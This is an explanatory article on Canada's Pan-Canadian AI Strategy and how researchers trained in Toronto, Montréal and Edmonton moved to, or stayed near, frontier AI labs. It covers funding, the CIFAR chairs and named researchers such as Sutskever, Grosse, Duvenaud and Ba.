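# How researchers moved from Canada's AI institutes to the frontier AI labs

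## The strategy and the departures it was meant to stop

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a federal programme that funds AI researchers and their institutes in Canada and, since its renewal in 2021, commercial uses of AI. When Canada launched it in 2017, no other country had announced a national AI strategy, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2022), the department in charge of the programme.

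The strategy was partly meant to stop AI researchers from leaving Canada, but many left anyway. People who studied in Toronto, Montréal and Edmonton have helped found and staff the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But some of them left years before the strategy began in 2017, and a departure in 2013, for example, can't be used to judge whether it worked.

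### Toronto, Montréal and Edmonton

Canada's standing in AI goes back to three university researchers and their groups: Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. Hinton and Bengio worked on deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple connected units learns patterns from large amounts of data. Sutton worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward.

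Recognition came late. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with the French researcher Yann LeCun. Sutton shared the 2024 award with the American Andrew Barto (Forster, 2026, *Canada's place at the AI frontier*). Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

For much of the time before that, the work was unfashionable. One of its few steady backers was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together scientists from different universities to work on long-term questions. CIFAR started an AI programme in 1983, and *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017) describes Hinton as its central figure. Progress was slow, and other computer scientists regarded the researchers involved as fringe. Bengio told Smith that it would have been easier to give up and move to a more popular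 subject.

Then computers became fast enough for the theory to work in practice. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used a deep neural network to win ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Companies that handled huge amounts of pictures, speech and text now had a commercial reason to want people who could build such systems. Few people could, and a good share of them had studied with Hinton, Bengio or their colleagues. Bengio told Smith that by 2017 the speech recognition in ordinary phones relied on methods from Montréal. Student interest grew too. An undergraduate machine-learning class in Toronto had 25 students when Richard Zemel first taught it and 520 some fifteen years later.

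### Why graduates left, and how many

Canada could train AI specialists but had few jobs for them. Jonathan Schaeffer, then dean of science at the University of Alberta, made this complaint in the university's March 2017 opinion article *Canada must focus its AI vision*. He and his colleagues had trouble naming even a few Canadian companies with ten or more AI specialists, but could easily list foreign ones with hundreds, many of them graduates of Canadian programmes. Microsoft had just bought Maluuba, a rare commercial success in Montréal.

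People at the other centres had the same experience. Doina Precup, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montréal, told Smith in late 2017 that only three years earlier she would not have advised a doctoral graduate to look for a research job in Canada. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, which Cameron Schuler ran, had trained students for fifteen years without places in the country to send them. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubted that more training would help by itself. "It doesn't matter how many we train," he said in *Vector Institute*, a University of Toronto article about the city's new AI institute. He argued that graduates would leave unless Canadian employers could match the pay elsewhere and offer projects as interesting.

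It is much harder to establish how many had left. Schaeffer gave the most direct figure, reporting that fewer than half of the 75 master's and doctoral students he had supervised to graduation over 33 years still lived in Canada. He added that few of his former students had jobs that used their AI training, and that his colleagues had similar numbers. This is first-hand evidence from one of the three centres, but it is one professor's tally in an article that called for public money. It also covers three decades in which the field changed greatly, and it doesn't separate those who went to companies from those who went to foreign universities.

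Brock University's *Brain Drain* (2018) describes a larger study of the years just before the strategy. Researchers at Brock and the University of Toronto followed graduates of selected science, technology, engineering and mathematics programmes at three universities (Waterloo, Toronto and British Columbia). About one in four of those who graduated in 2015 and 2016 left the country, most of them for the United States. Among software engineers the share was two-thirds, according to Quartz's *Alarm bells should be going off in Canada's STEM industry*. Silicon Valley's pull on technical graduates was therefore strong, but the study did not single out machine-learning researchers with doctorates, who are a different group from software engineers. It also did not sample Montréal or Edmonton, where two of the three AI centres are.

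In 2019, Element AI, a Canadian AI company, produced the closest thing to a count of AI researchers. It looked at where researchers went to work after their doctorates and put Canada's outflow at 45 per cent of its talent pool and its inflow at 33 per cent, as reported in BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. The United States had an outflow of 18 per cent and an inflow of 21 per cent. Canada therefore lost more researchers than it gained, but many moved in each direction, and a foreign student who went home after a Toronto doctorate would presumably add to the outflow.

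Element AI drew its data from researchers who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. The strategy had launched by then, but anyone who already had a doctorate had done most of the work for it before the launch, so the figures mainly describe the earlier pattern.

Some online sources make a more dramatic claim, that more than 60 per cent of Canada's doctoral graduates in machine learning joined American technology companies within two years. They usually attribute it to a 2016 analysis but give no author or title, and no original study has come to light. The figure may be roughly right. But nobody seems to have published a sound count of where Canada's machine-learning graduates went after their doctorates before 2017, so there is no firm starting rate against which to judge whether the strategy reduced departures.

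### The plan of 2017

In its March 2017 budget, the Government of Canada (2017) proposed $125 million for a strategy on AI research and talent, with CIFAR to administer the money. (All amounts here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) Canadian talent and ideas were in demand around the world, the government wrote, but "activity needs to remain in Canada to harness the benefits". The strategy's two immediate aims were to "retain and attract top academic talent" and to "increase the number of post ..." in AI and deep learning. It was also meant to encourage the three centres to work together and to make Canada a leading destination for companies that wanted to invest in AI.

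Whether the strategy succeeded depends partly on which version of its goal one reads. The budget refers to academic talent, while a 2018 web page, CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gives a wider goal, to "attract and retain outstanding AI talent in Canadian universities and industry". A professor who gives up a university post to work for Google in Toronto is a loss under the budget's wording but arguably a success under CIFAR's, since the professor still works in Canada. The government also wanted foreign companies to invest, so it was inviting in the employers that had been hiring Canadian graduates away.

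Canada later reported the strategy's objectives to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lists them in *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025). They include more skilled graduates "in Canada", closer cooperation between research centres and industry, and work on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, for which CIFAR set up a separate programme, AI & Society. None of them sets a target for the share of graduates who should stay.

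Most of the money went through three institutes. Amii in Edmonton and Mila in Montréal, which Bengio founded, already existed. The third, the Vector Institute in Toronto, opened on 30 March 2017. The Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017) gave its aim as "producing, attracting and retaining" the best people in the field. The federal finance minister and the premier of Ontario came to the launch, and the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) set out what CIFAR would pay for there: research chairs, graduate training, and national activities for chairs and students. Each institute had one of the three pioneers in its leading scientific role. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* shows that regional lobbying, as well as science, helped shape the arrangement.

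AI research in these cities also had other sources of money. Smith lists $100 million from Québec for AI in Montréal and $50 million from Ontario for Vector. In September 2016, before the strategy, another federal fund had given $93.6 million to three Montréal institutions for deep learning. Gertler (2017) reports in *Uber's new Toronto research hub is a big win for Canada* that more than 30 companies also supported Vector. A researcher who stayed in Montréal in 2018 might have done so because of the strategy, the province's money, or the new company laboratories in the city. ISED's evaluators acknowledged that they could not easily isolate the effect of the federal contribution.

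### What a chair is

The strategy's main way of keeping researchers in Canada was the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program. A chair is a researcher at a Canadian university or institute whom the strategy funds for five years. One of the three institutes nominates each chair, and CIFAR approves the choice. ISED puts the chairs' share of the original budget at $86.5 million, or 69 per cent.

Chairs can spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administration and minor equipment. In one institute's accounts for January 2019 to March 2021, ISED's evaluators found that 42 per cent went to students' pay and training and 40 per cent to the chairs' salary supplements. The supplements narrow the gap between a professor's income and an industry offer, and the student funding lets professors take on students without first finding another grant to pay them. The programme also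 allows chairs to work outside the university. Interviewees told the evaluators that the freedom to hold a joint position with a company helped attract researchers to Canada and keep them there.

In 2017 CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein, expected to have enough money to fund 40 to 50 senior researchers, and the three centres hoped to train up to 300 postgraduates a year. Split among that many senior researchers, the chairs' budget would have come to roughly $350,000 to $430,000 a year per researcher, to cover students, equipment and a salary supplement.

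The reasoning was that students follow professors. Tomi Poutanen, one of Vector's founders, told ITBusiness.ca, "If you attract the world's best you retain the graduates". The argument is plausible during the doctorate, when a student has to be where the supervisor is, but weaker after graduation. A new graduate who wants to keep working with the best people may well find them at a company in San Francisco, and the chairs programme pays nothing towards that person's next job. Agrawal's point about pay and projects applies to these graduates. The strategy addressed this indirectly, through a critical mass of professors and students that was meant to draw companies to Canada, which would then do the hiring.

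### The renewal and the turn to commercial use

The government renewed the strategy in its 2021 budget with $443.8 million for 2021 to 2031, and the minister of innovation formally launched this second phase in June 2022. CIFAR's share was up to $208 million (Sandusky, 2022, *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The total was more than three times the original, but much of the increase was for commercial uses of AI rather than for researchers. The superclusters, a federal scheme of business-led technology networks, received $125 million to bring AI products to market, and Amii, Mila and Vector shared $60 million to help businesses develop and use AI. These two items made up about 42 per cent of the renewal. A further $40 million went to computing capacity for researchers and $8.6 million to technical standards.

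Of CIFAR's $208 million, $48 million was for its general research programmes, which cover subjects from genetics to quantum materials. That left about $160 million for AI talent and research over ten years, or $16 million a year, compared with a planned $25 million a year in the first phase. The actual drop was smaller, because the first phase's money had been slow to start and CIFAR had received an average of $16.5 million a year. Still, the annual sum for keeping researchers had not grown, although competition for them had increased. CIFAR also did not spread the money evenly over the decade, and by May 2026 it had allocated the last of its funding for chairs, according to The Logic (2026).

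According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), the reason for the shift was that Canada was strong in research but slow to use the results, and many of its firms sold their intellectual property or moved abroad. In 2024 the government added $174 million to the second phase (ISED, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

Canada's current plan is "AI for All", set out in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It has six pillars and places researchers under the one on computing, data and infrastructure under Canadian control. Its main numerical targets are for jobs and business adoption of AI.

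### Who counts for or against the strategy

The simplest dividing line is March 2017. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, completed his doctorate under Hinton before the strategy or the Vector Institute existed, so his training reflects earlier public funding. The same is true of everyone who finished and left before that spring. Their departures help explain why Ottawa acted, but they cannot show that the strategy failed. They are evidence about the older arrangement, in which governments paid for research and graduate training but few Canadian companies hired the graduates.

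Mila and Amii are both older than the strategy, so a list of their former students at OpenAI or Google DeepMind can mix people from before and after it.

The strategy was also announced before its money reached anyone. ISED records strategy payments to CIFAR of only $87,000 in 2017 and $5.7 million in 2018, then $22.8 million in 2019. CIFAR named the first 29 chairs in 2018. A student who began a doctorate in Toronto in 2014 and joined an American lab in 2018 therefore left after the strategy was announced, but had received little or nothing from it. Such a case is some evidence of whether the jobs on offer in Canada had improved by then. Evidence on the chairs themselves has to come from the researchers who held them and from students who worked in their groups from about 2019 onwards.

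## How researchers moved from Canadian universities to the frontier labs

Canadian universities lost researchers to the frontier labs in several ways. Google bought an entire research group. Labs hired new graduates, often after an internship, and employed professors who kept their university posts. Other researchers founded their own labs. Google's purchase and much of the graduate hiring happened before the strategy began in 2017. The professors joined Anthropic after that, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was also founded after 2017. These cases involve the kind of people the strategy aimed to keep.

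### Google buys a research group

Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky incorporated DNNresearch in 2012, the year they won the ImageNet contest. Google bought the company in March 2013. It had three employees and no product, and the price was US$44 million, according to 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*.

The Chinese company Baidu had tried to recruit Hinton first, and he responded by holding an auction. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, all made offers, and Hinton stopped the auction at US$44 million because he preferred Google. The university's announcement gave no price, so the figure comes from later accounts such as Metz's.

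Besides money, Google could offer computing power that no university could match. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run "models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". The offer was well chosen, because the ImageNet result had just shown how much a neural network could gain from more data and faster computers.

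Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, but Hinton divided his time between the company and the University of Toronto, as the university's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) explains. He would work at Google's Toronto office and spend several months a year at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google also agreed to support his graduate students in the department without directing their research, and it had recently given his group $600,000. Hinton welcomed the chance to "keep my research here in Toronto".

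Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he is now a professor emeritus at Toronto. In late 2025 the university accepted $10 million from Google and added $10 million of its own to create a Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence, according to its student newspaper, The Varsity (2026).

The sale shows how far apart the two sides were. Four years later, Ottawa would try to keep people like these with salary supplements.

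### Hiring new graduates

Many graduates had first worked for their future employers as interns. A doctoral student would spend a few months at a company, publish a paper with its staff and return to finish the thesis, sometimes with a job waiting. Universities lost far more when these students left to join the companies than they did during the internships.

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, recruited from both Edmonton and Toronto. David Silver finished a doctorate with Sutton at Alberta in 2009, on programs that play the board game Go, and later led DeepMind's AlphaGo project. Volodymyr Mnih took a master's degree at Alberta and then a doctorate with Hinton in Toronto. At DeepMind he was lead author of a 2013 paper on a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images. The program combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, and Mnih had studied in the Canadian cities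 strongest in each, Edmonton and Toronto.

Both men finished before 2017. Silver is also British, so he was going home when he took a job in London. A count of departures would include him as a Canadian loss, although it is hard to see how Canadian policy could have kept him. He left DeepMind in early 2026 to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence.

Ian Goodfellow, an American, completed his doctorate with Yoshua Bengio in Montréal in 2014 and went to Google. He joined OpenAI in 2016, returned to Google a year later, and then worked at Apple and Google DeepMind, without taking a job at a Canadian institution. Samy Bengio, Yoshua's brother and another Université de Montréal graduate, also went to Google and now does AI research at Apple, as Forster reports.

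There is some direct evidence of what this generation was paid, because OpenAI began as a non-profit and had to disclose its highest salaries. Its 2016 tax return listed more than US$1.9 million for Sutskever and more than US$800,000 for Goodfellow, who had arrived in March. Goodfellow was two years past his doctorate, and even his pay was far above a professor's salary.

Ryan Lowe was a doctoral student at McGill and Mila before the strategy began in 2017. He interned at OpenAI that year and later joined its staff, where he led work on training language models to follow instructions. He has since left the company. In 2025 he was first author of a paper on aligning AI and institutions, and his co-authors included David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor.

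Cem Anil and Juhan Bae are clearer examples of what happened under the strategy. Anil finished an undergraduate degree at Toronto in 2019 and then a doctorate at the university and the Vector Institute, supervised by Hinton and the Toronto professor Roger Grosse. He became a research scientist at Anthropic. Bae was also Grosse's doctoral student. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described a project the three had carried out at Anthropic. He described himself as a visiting researcher and the two students as "working at Anthropic".

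The project shows why a student in this field might want to work inside a lab. The group wanted to know which examples in a model's training data had most affected something the model wrote. They used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one example carried slightly more weight. The calculation gets harder as the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, grows. The largest models in earlier publications had hundreds of millions of parameters, while the Anthropic project worked with models of up to about 50 billion.

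The researchers needed a large model because the interesting results didn't appear in smaller ones. In one test, they looked for the training text behind a model's answer to a school arithmetic problem about selling clips. For a model with 800 million parameters, the search found a passage that shared little with the problem except the word "clips", while for the 50-billion-parameter model it found step-by-step reasoning about similar arithmetic. Getting such results required searching around 10 million stretches of training text.

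To do the same work at a university, the researchers would have needed the model and its training data as well as the computers. The strategy's renewal paid for computing, but more computers would not have given a Toronto student access to Anthropic's models or data.

### Professors with two employers

Grosse and Duvenaud took jobs at Anthropic while keeping their professorships. Hinton had made a similar arrangement with Google a decade earlier, and Sutton worked at DeepMind's Edmonton office while remaining at the University of Alberta. But Grosse and Duvenaud's cases are directly relevant to the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy because they held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the strategy funds, when they went to Anthropic.

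Grosse and Duvenaud both came to Toronto from the United States. Grosse had studied at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Duvenaud had earned his first two degrees in Manitoba and British Columbia and a doctorate at Cambridge, then held a research post at Harvard. He joined the University of Toronto in July 2016, eight months before the strategy. The press coverage listed in his CV includes a July 2017 *Globe and Mail* article headlined "Finally, a way to halt Canada's 'brain drain'".

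Six years later, Duvenaud was at Anthropic. He says he worked there from June 2023 to October 2024 and led a team of five who designed safety evaluations. He then returned to the same job in Toronto. On his web page, he calls the 16-month absence an "extended sabbatical".

Grosse's arrangement has lasted longer. He was a visiting researcher when he gave his talk in 2023. He now describes himself as an associate professor at Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, and he still lists his chair. The Vector Institute's page *Roger Grosse* marks him as on leave and names him as a chair.

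A CIFAR chair can keep the title while working for a foreign lab, and CIFAR renewed the awards of both Roger Grosse and Duvenaud. CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* dates his first appointment to 2017 and his renewal to 2023, when he was already visiting Anthropic. Duvenaud became a chair in 2021, and CIFAR renewed his award in 2026, after his return.

Duvenaud's CV lists $750,000 for the chair in 2021 and the same amount in 2026. Each award comes to $150,000 a year over a five-year term, less than half of what the original plan would have allowed for each senior researcher. That was too small, compared with the salaries OpenAI had paid in 2016, to decide whether a professor took a lab's offer. The chair may still have helped with the decision to return, since it paid for students and came with a professor's freedom to choose research topics.

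The University of Toronto used private money to strengthen its ties with Duvenaud and Grosse. In 2024 Duvenaud received $500,000 as the first holder of a new chair at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a university centre endowed by two business leaders. The university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* also announced new positions there for Grosse.

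The effects on students are mixed. A professor on leave may keep supervising. Duvenaud, for example, published papers in 2023 and 2024 with Dami Choi, a Toronto doctoral student he had worked with since 2018. Grosse's students took part in research on one of the leading models, which they could not have done in Toronto. But when a supervisor works at a lab, the lab becomes an obvious place for students to look for a job. In 2017 the strategy's supporters argued that graduates would stay if Canada kept the best professors. Anil kept the same supervisor but went to Anthropic because the supervisor was also working there.

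Undergraduates and new applicants probably lose the most when a well-known professor takes a full-time job elsewhere. The university still lists the professor in its directory, but someone else has to teach the course, and the professor can't take on many new students.

### Founding a lab

Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI in San Francisco. He had left Toronto almost three years earlier, so the move did not take him from a Canadian employer. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. He became its chief executive in 2025.

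He kept his ties with Toronto. A 2019 paper on generative models, which learn to produce new data, lists him alongside Duvenaud and members of Duvenaud's group. Such joint work gives a university some benefit from a researcher it has lost, but migration statistics don't record it.

xAI is a more recent case and a more awkward one for the strategy. Musk started the company in 2023 with a founding team of 12 that included three people from the University of Toronto: Jimmy Ba, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Guodong Zhang. Ba, a former student of Hinton, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for training neural networks that has become standard. The Next Web (2026) puts its citations at more than 95,000. He became an assistant professor at Toronto in 2018, and in his papers he acknowledges support from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program.

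Wu and Zhang received their Toronto doctorates in 2023, according to The Varsity, and had worked at other technology companies before they joined xAI. Wu was publishing with Duvenaud by 2017 and Zhang by 2018, so they did most of their doctoral research while the strategy was in operation. Wu had also been Ba's student before the two became co-founders of xAI. Grosse and Anil were likewise a professor and former student at the same lab.

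Ba kept his university post and, according to his website, continued to supervise graduate students throughout his time at xAI. He seems to have taught classes until at least 2022, which The Varsity inferred from student reviews. The university promoted a magazine profile of him rather than treating his second job as a loss, and it reported that the first news of his work with Musk had brought it 141 media mentions.

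None of the three is still at xAI. Ba, who had led research and safety there, announced his departure in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*). Wu left the same month. Zhang, who had overseen the company's image generator, followed in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. Ba was still a Toronto professor when The Varsity covered the departures, so he could return to full-time academic work more easily than Wu or Zhang.

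### Staying and coming back

Researchers could also start an AI company in Toronto, as Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang did in 2019 when they founded Cohere to build language models for businesses. Gomez had been an undergraduate at the University of Toronto and an intern at Google, where he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He was still one of Cohere's leaders in November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Shopify, Cohere leaders join call for Jensen Huang to be reinstated* (2026).

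Cohere also gave Toronto's professors a local company to work with. Duvenaud advised it on research from January 2021 until June 2023, the month he started at Anthropic.

Canada has few companies like Cohere partly because capital is scarce. Private investors put US$286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and US$4.3 billion into AI in Canada, according to Stanford University figures that Forster cites. The United States received about 66 times as much investment with about eight times the population. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, told Forster that almost every other Western country also loses talent to Silicon Valley. If Mullin is right, part of the outflow has little to do with Canadian policy.

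Some researchers have come back from companies, but not always from abroad. Hugo Larochelle earned his doctorate in Montréal with Bengio, led Google's research group in the city from 2016, and became Mila's scientific director in 2025. He still held that post in July 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026, *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*). Canada had not lost him while he was at Google, at least under CIFAR's goal of keeping talent in "universities and industry".

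Sanja Fidler, a University of Toronto computer scientist, made a similar move when she left the American chip maker Nvidia in 2026 after eight years and started Veeda, which develops models for machines that act in the physical world. Veeda is based in Toronto and has raised more than US$90 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Star researcher Sanja Fidler raises over US$90M for world model startup*). Duvenaud's return from Anthropic is the best example of a chair who went to a frontier lab and then resumed full-time university work, but it is only one example, and he had never given up his university post.

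### Who belongs on the list

Lists of lost Canadian talent can be very long, depending on who qualifies. The best-known recent one is the Dominion List of companies that Canadians have built in the United States, which Antoine Nivard, a venture capitalist in San Francisco, created in 2026. By August it included 552 companies that had together raised more than US$600 billion, according to *The list tracking Canada's tech exodus* (McLauchlan, 2026).

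Nivard counts people as having a Canadian connection if they are citizens, were born in Canada or studied there. The list can therefore include someone who was born in Canada and left as a child, or a foreigner who came for a degree and went home. It covers technology companies in general, and the people McLauchlan names include founders with no link to AI research. The US$600 billion is the total the companies raised, including those where a Canadian was one of several founders.

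The list still suits Nivard's purpose. He regards successful founders as one of Canada's great exports and "a point of pride rather than a grievance". Others have used his figures as evidence of policy failure, but the figures are much too broad for that. They include Sutskever, for example, who left Toronto four years before the strategy began.

Chris Olah, a Canadian co-founder of Anthropic, is a good test of the definition. In July 2026 he said of the research culture in Toronto, Montréal and Edmonton, "I was formed by that culture", but he is not known to have graduated from any of the three institutes or to have received money from the strategy. He therefore belongs on a list of Canadians who founded AI labs, but not on a list of researchers who left after the strategy funded them.

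Most of the famous researchers trained before the strategy began. Sutskever, Krizhevsky, Mnih, Silver and Goodfellow had all finished by 2014. Ba did much of his best-known work before 2017, and Lowe's doctorate began before the strategy and ended after it started. That leaves Anil, Bae, Zhang and probably Wu, who did most of their doctoral work under the strategy and then went to frontier labs. Grosse, Duvenaud and Ba, professors supported by the chairs programme, also went to frontier labs. Duvenaud is back at the university full-time, and Ba has left xAI.

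This short list can't show what share of researchers left, because people who joined famous companies are easier to find than a Vector graduate who took a research job in Toronto and got no press coverage.

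## The labs' Canadian offices and how many researchers stayed

A researcher could also join a foreign lab without leaving Canada, because several of the labs opened research offices in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton. Staff at these offices live and pay tax in Canada, and some teach or supervise students at a nearby university. These staff count as retained under CIFAR's goal of keeping talent in "universities and industry", but their foreign employer chooses the projects, normally owns the code and patents, and can close the office.

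### Google, Facebook and DeepMind arrive

Most of the offices opened within a year of one another. Google, which had employed Hinton in Toronto since 2013, started a research group in Montréal under Hugo Larochelle in November 2016 and announced a Toronto group, with Hinton, in the spring of 2017. DeepMind opened its Edmonton office that July. Facebook, now Meta, opened a Montréal lab in September under Joelle Pineau, a McGill professor. In October, DeepMind added a Montréal office under Pineau's colleague Doina Precup, who had seen few research jobs in Canada three years earlier.

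The companies mostly opened these offices where the professors already were and hired them to run the offices. The strategy's funding can't explain the openings, because Google's Montréal group came four months before the strategy and the others came before Ottawa had paid out much under it. The announcement may have helped.

Some of those people have since left their first corporate employer for Canadian companies. Pineau left Meta in 2025 for Cohere, a Toronto company, and has since become an adviser to a new lab at Vention, a Montréal automation firm with 16 researchers, according to *Vention launches physical AI lab to make robots better at manufacturing* (Hemmadi, 2026).

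### What happened in Edmonton

DeepMind's Edmonton office is the best test of how a research office affects retention, because it has already closed. In its 2017 announcement, DeepMind wrote that nearly a dozen University of Alberta graduates had joined its staff, that it had helped pay for doctoral places there, and that Sutton had become its first adviser in 2010. It chose Sutton and two other Alberta professors, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, to lead the office, and all three kept their university posts.

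DeepMind's office opened with 10 employees, according to Amii. One of them, Adam White, was returning to Canada. Six others had co-written a paper on DeepStack, a program that plays poker better than most professionals. DeepMind hoped to attract more researchers to the region and help keep them there.

On 24 January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would close DeepMind's Edmonton office. Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023) quotes the company's explanation that the office cost more to operate because DeepMind ran the site itself, while its other offices abroad were inside Google buildings. DeepMind kept its groups in Montréal and Toronto. Alphabet was cutting about 12,000 of its 186,000 jobs at the time.

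The subject of the research may also have mattered. *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and Google urgently wanted products built on large language models. The Edmonton group mainly did long-term work on reinforcement learning. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, thought it "entirely possible" that the company had sacrificed other areas for language models, though he stressed that he was speculating. In November 2021, fourteen months before Alphabet closed the office, Sutton had told The Logic that both DeepMind and Alphabet understood how long his kind of research takes.

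Alphabet offered the researchers jobs at other DeepMind offices and laid off staff in support roles, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*. Alphabet would not say how many people worked in Edmonton. Linke guessed fewer than 100, since the office took up half a floor of Amii's building.

Many of the people who can be traced stayed. Sutton said at once that he, Bowling and Pilarski would remain in Alberta. Within two months, four former employees had founded Artificial Agency, which makes AI for video-game characters. BetaKit's *Ex-DeepMind researchers secure $17 million CAD* names them as Brian Tanner, Alex Kearney, Andrew Butcher and Mike Johanson and places the company in Edmonton. The Logic found that by mid-2025 Artificial Agency and RL Core, another start-up founded by former staff, together employed more people than the DeepMind office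 ever had.

The start-ups are good for Edmonton, but they also employ people who never worked for DeepMind, and researchers who accepted a transfer are harder to trace than those who founded companies. The closure suggests that the office was not the only thing keeping its senior people in Edmonton, since they still had university posts, former students and colleagues there after the company left.

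Sutton is the clearest example. The University of Alberta recruited him from the American company AT&T in 2003. Eight months after DeepMind's announcement, he became a partner in Keen Technologies, the AI company of the American programmer John Carmack, while remaining a professor, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and Amii's chief scientific adviser. In July 2026 he and his colleague Khurram Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab. They want to build programs that learn continuously from experience instead of from huge stored datasets, and their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts (Cole, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

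Reports differ on where Oak Lab is. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* puts it in Toronto, while BetaKit filed its story under Edmonton. Days before the launch, Alberta gave Amii $50 million over five years, and the province's technology minister named Sutton as one of the institute's leading minds (Government of Alberta, *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work*, 2026). Whichever city is correct, Sutton has worked for two foreign companies and started a third company while staying in Canada. But he was 60 when DeepMind arrived and had chosen Alberta long before, so his case is weak evidence of what a 28-year-old with a new doctorate would do.

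### OpenAI and Anthropic bring other things

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a different approach from the companies that came in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI had no Canadian office in October 2025. When BetaKit raised the subject, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, answered "stay tuned" (BetaKit, *Stay tuned*, 2025). Many Canadians were doing AI research in OpenAI's San Francisco office, so the company could hire them without a site in Canada.

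By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising remote jobs in Ontario, including one for a support engineer and one for a strategist on a team that deals with dangerous misuse in cybersecurity. Neither was a research job, though the same list included a research post abroad, in Zurich. That month another executive, George Osborne, called Canada "an obvious place to look" for a data centre but said the company had made no decision, according to Riehl (2026), in *OpenAI managing director says Canada an "obvious place" for data centre*.

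In July 2026, Anthropic announced its first large commitment, $10 million for Canadian research. The recipients include Amii, Mila, Vector, three universities and two hospitals. McLauchlan could not find out how the money would be divided, and at least part of it is credits for using Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Critics quickly questioned the $10 million figure. *Which LLMs are secretly Canadian?* (Rieger, 2026) cites Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, and who accepted the figure only if Claude credits count as investment. Simon Smith, an executive at the Toronto company Klick, doubted that credits would help researchers much, since Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. He suggested that Anthropic open a research lab in Canada instead.

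Credits let a researcher send questions to Claude and study the replies. That is enough for many projects, but work like Grosse, Anil and Bae's on influence functions required access to the model itself. A student who wants to do that kind of work still has a reason to move.

In October Anthropic signed a long-term lease at a $10-billion data-centre project in Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, its first in Canada. The developer, EverWind, plans to start with 95 megawatts in late 2027 and add 325 megawatts in 2028, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic signs lease for $10-billion Nova Scotia data centre* (2026). The site will run Claude for customers in Canada and elsewhere. Such a centre needs electricians and technicians, but it does very little to keep machine-learning researchers in the country, because they can use its computers from anywhere.

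The nearest thing to a new research office is Mistral's plan for offices in Montréal and Toronto, reported by Hemmadi (2026) in *French firm Mistral is hiring in Canada*. The French company, which develops open models, is recruiting researchers as well as engineers who install its systems for customers. Its main stated reason for the offices is business demand, and it had announced only one Canadian client when the article appeared, the Québec government. It is still unclear how much research the offices will do.

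### The federal counts

The best official figures on retention come from ISED's evaluation of the strategy's second phase. Its cover is dated January 2025, but the evaluators must have finished later, because they covered the period to 31 March 2025 and used data from that financial year.

The count of chairs was 129 in 2023–24, up from 113 two years earlier and close to the target of 135 for March 2026. CIFAR could therefore fill the posts, but the totals don't show how many holders stayed, because a new chair offsets one who leaves. Holders also don't necessarily work full-time in Canada, as Grosse's case shows.

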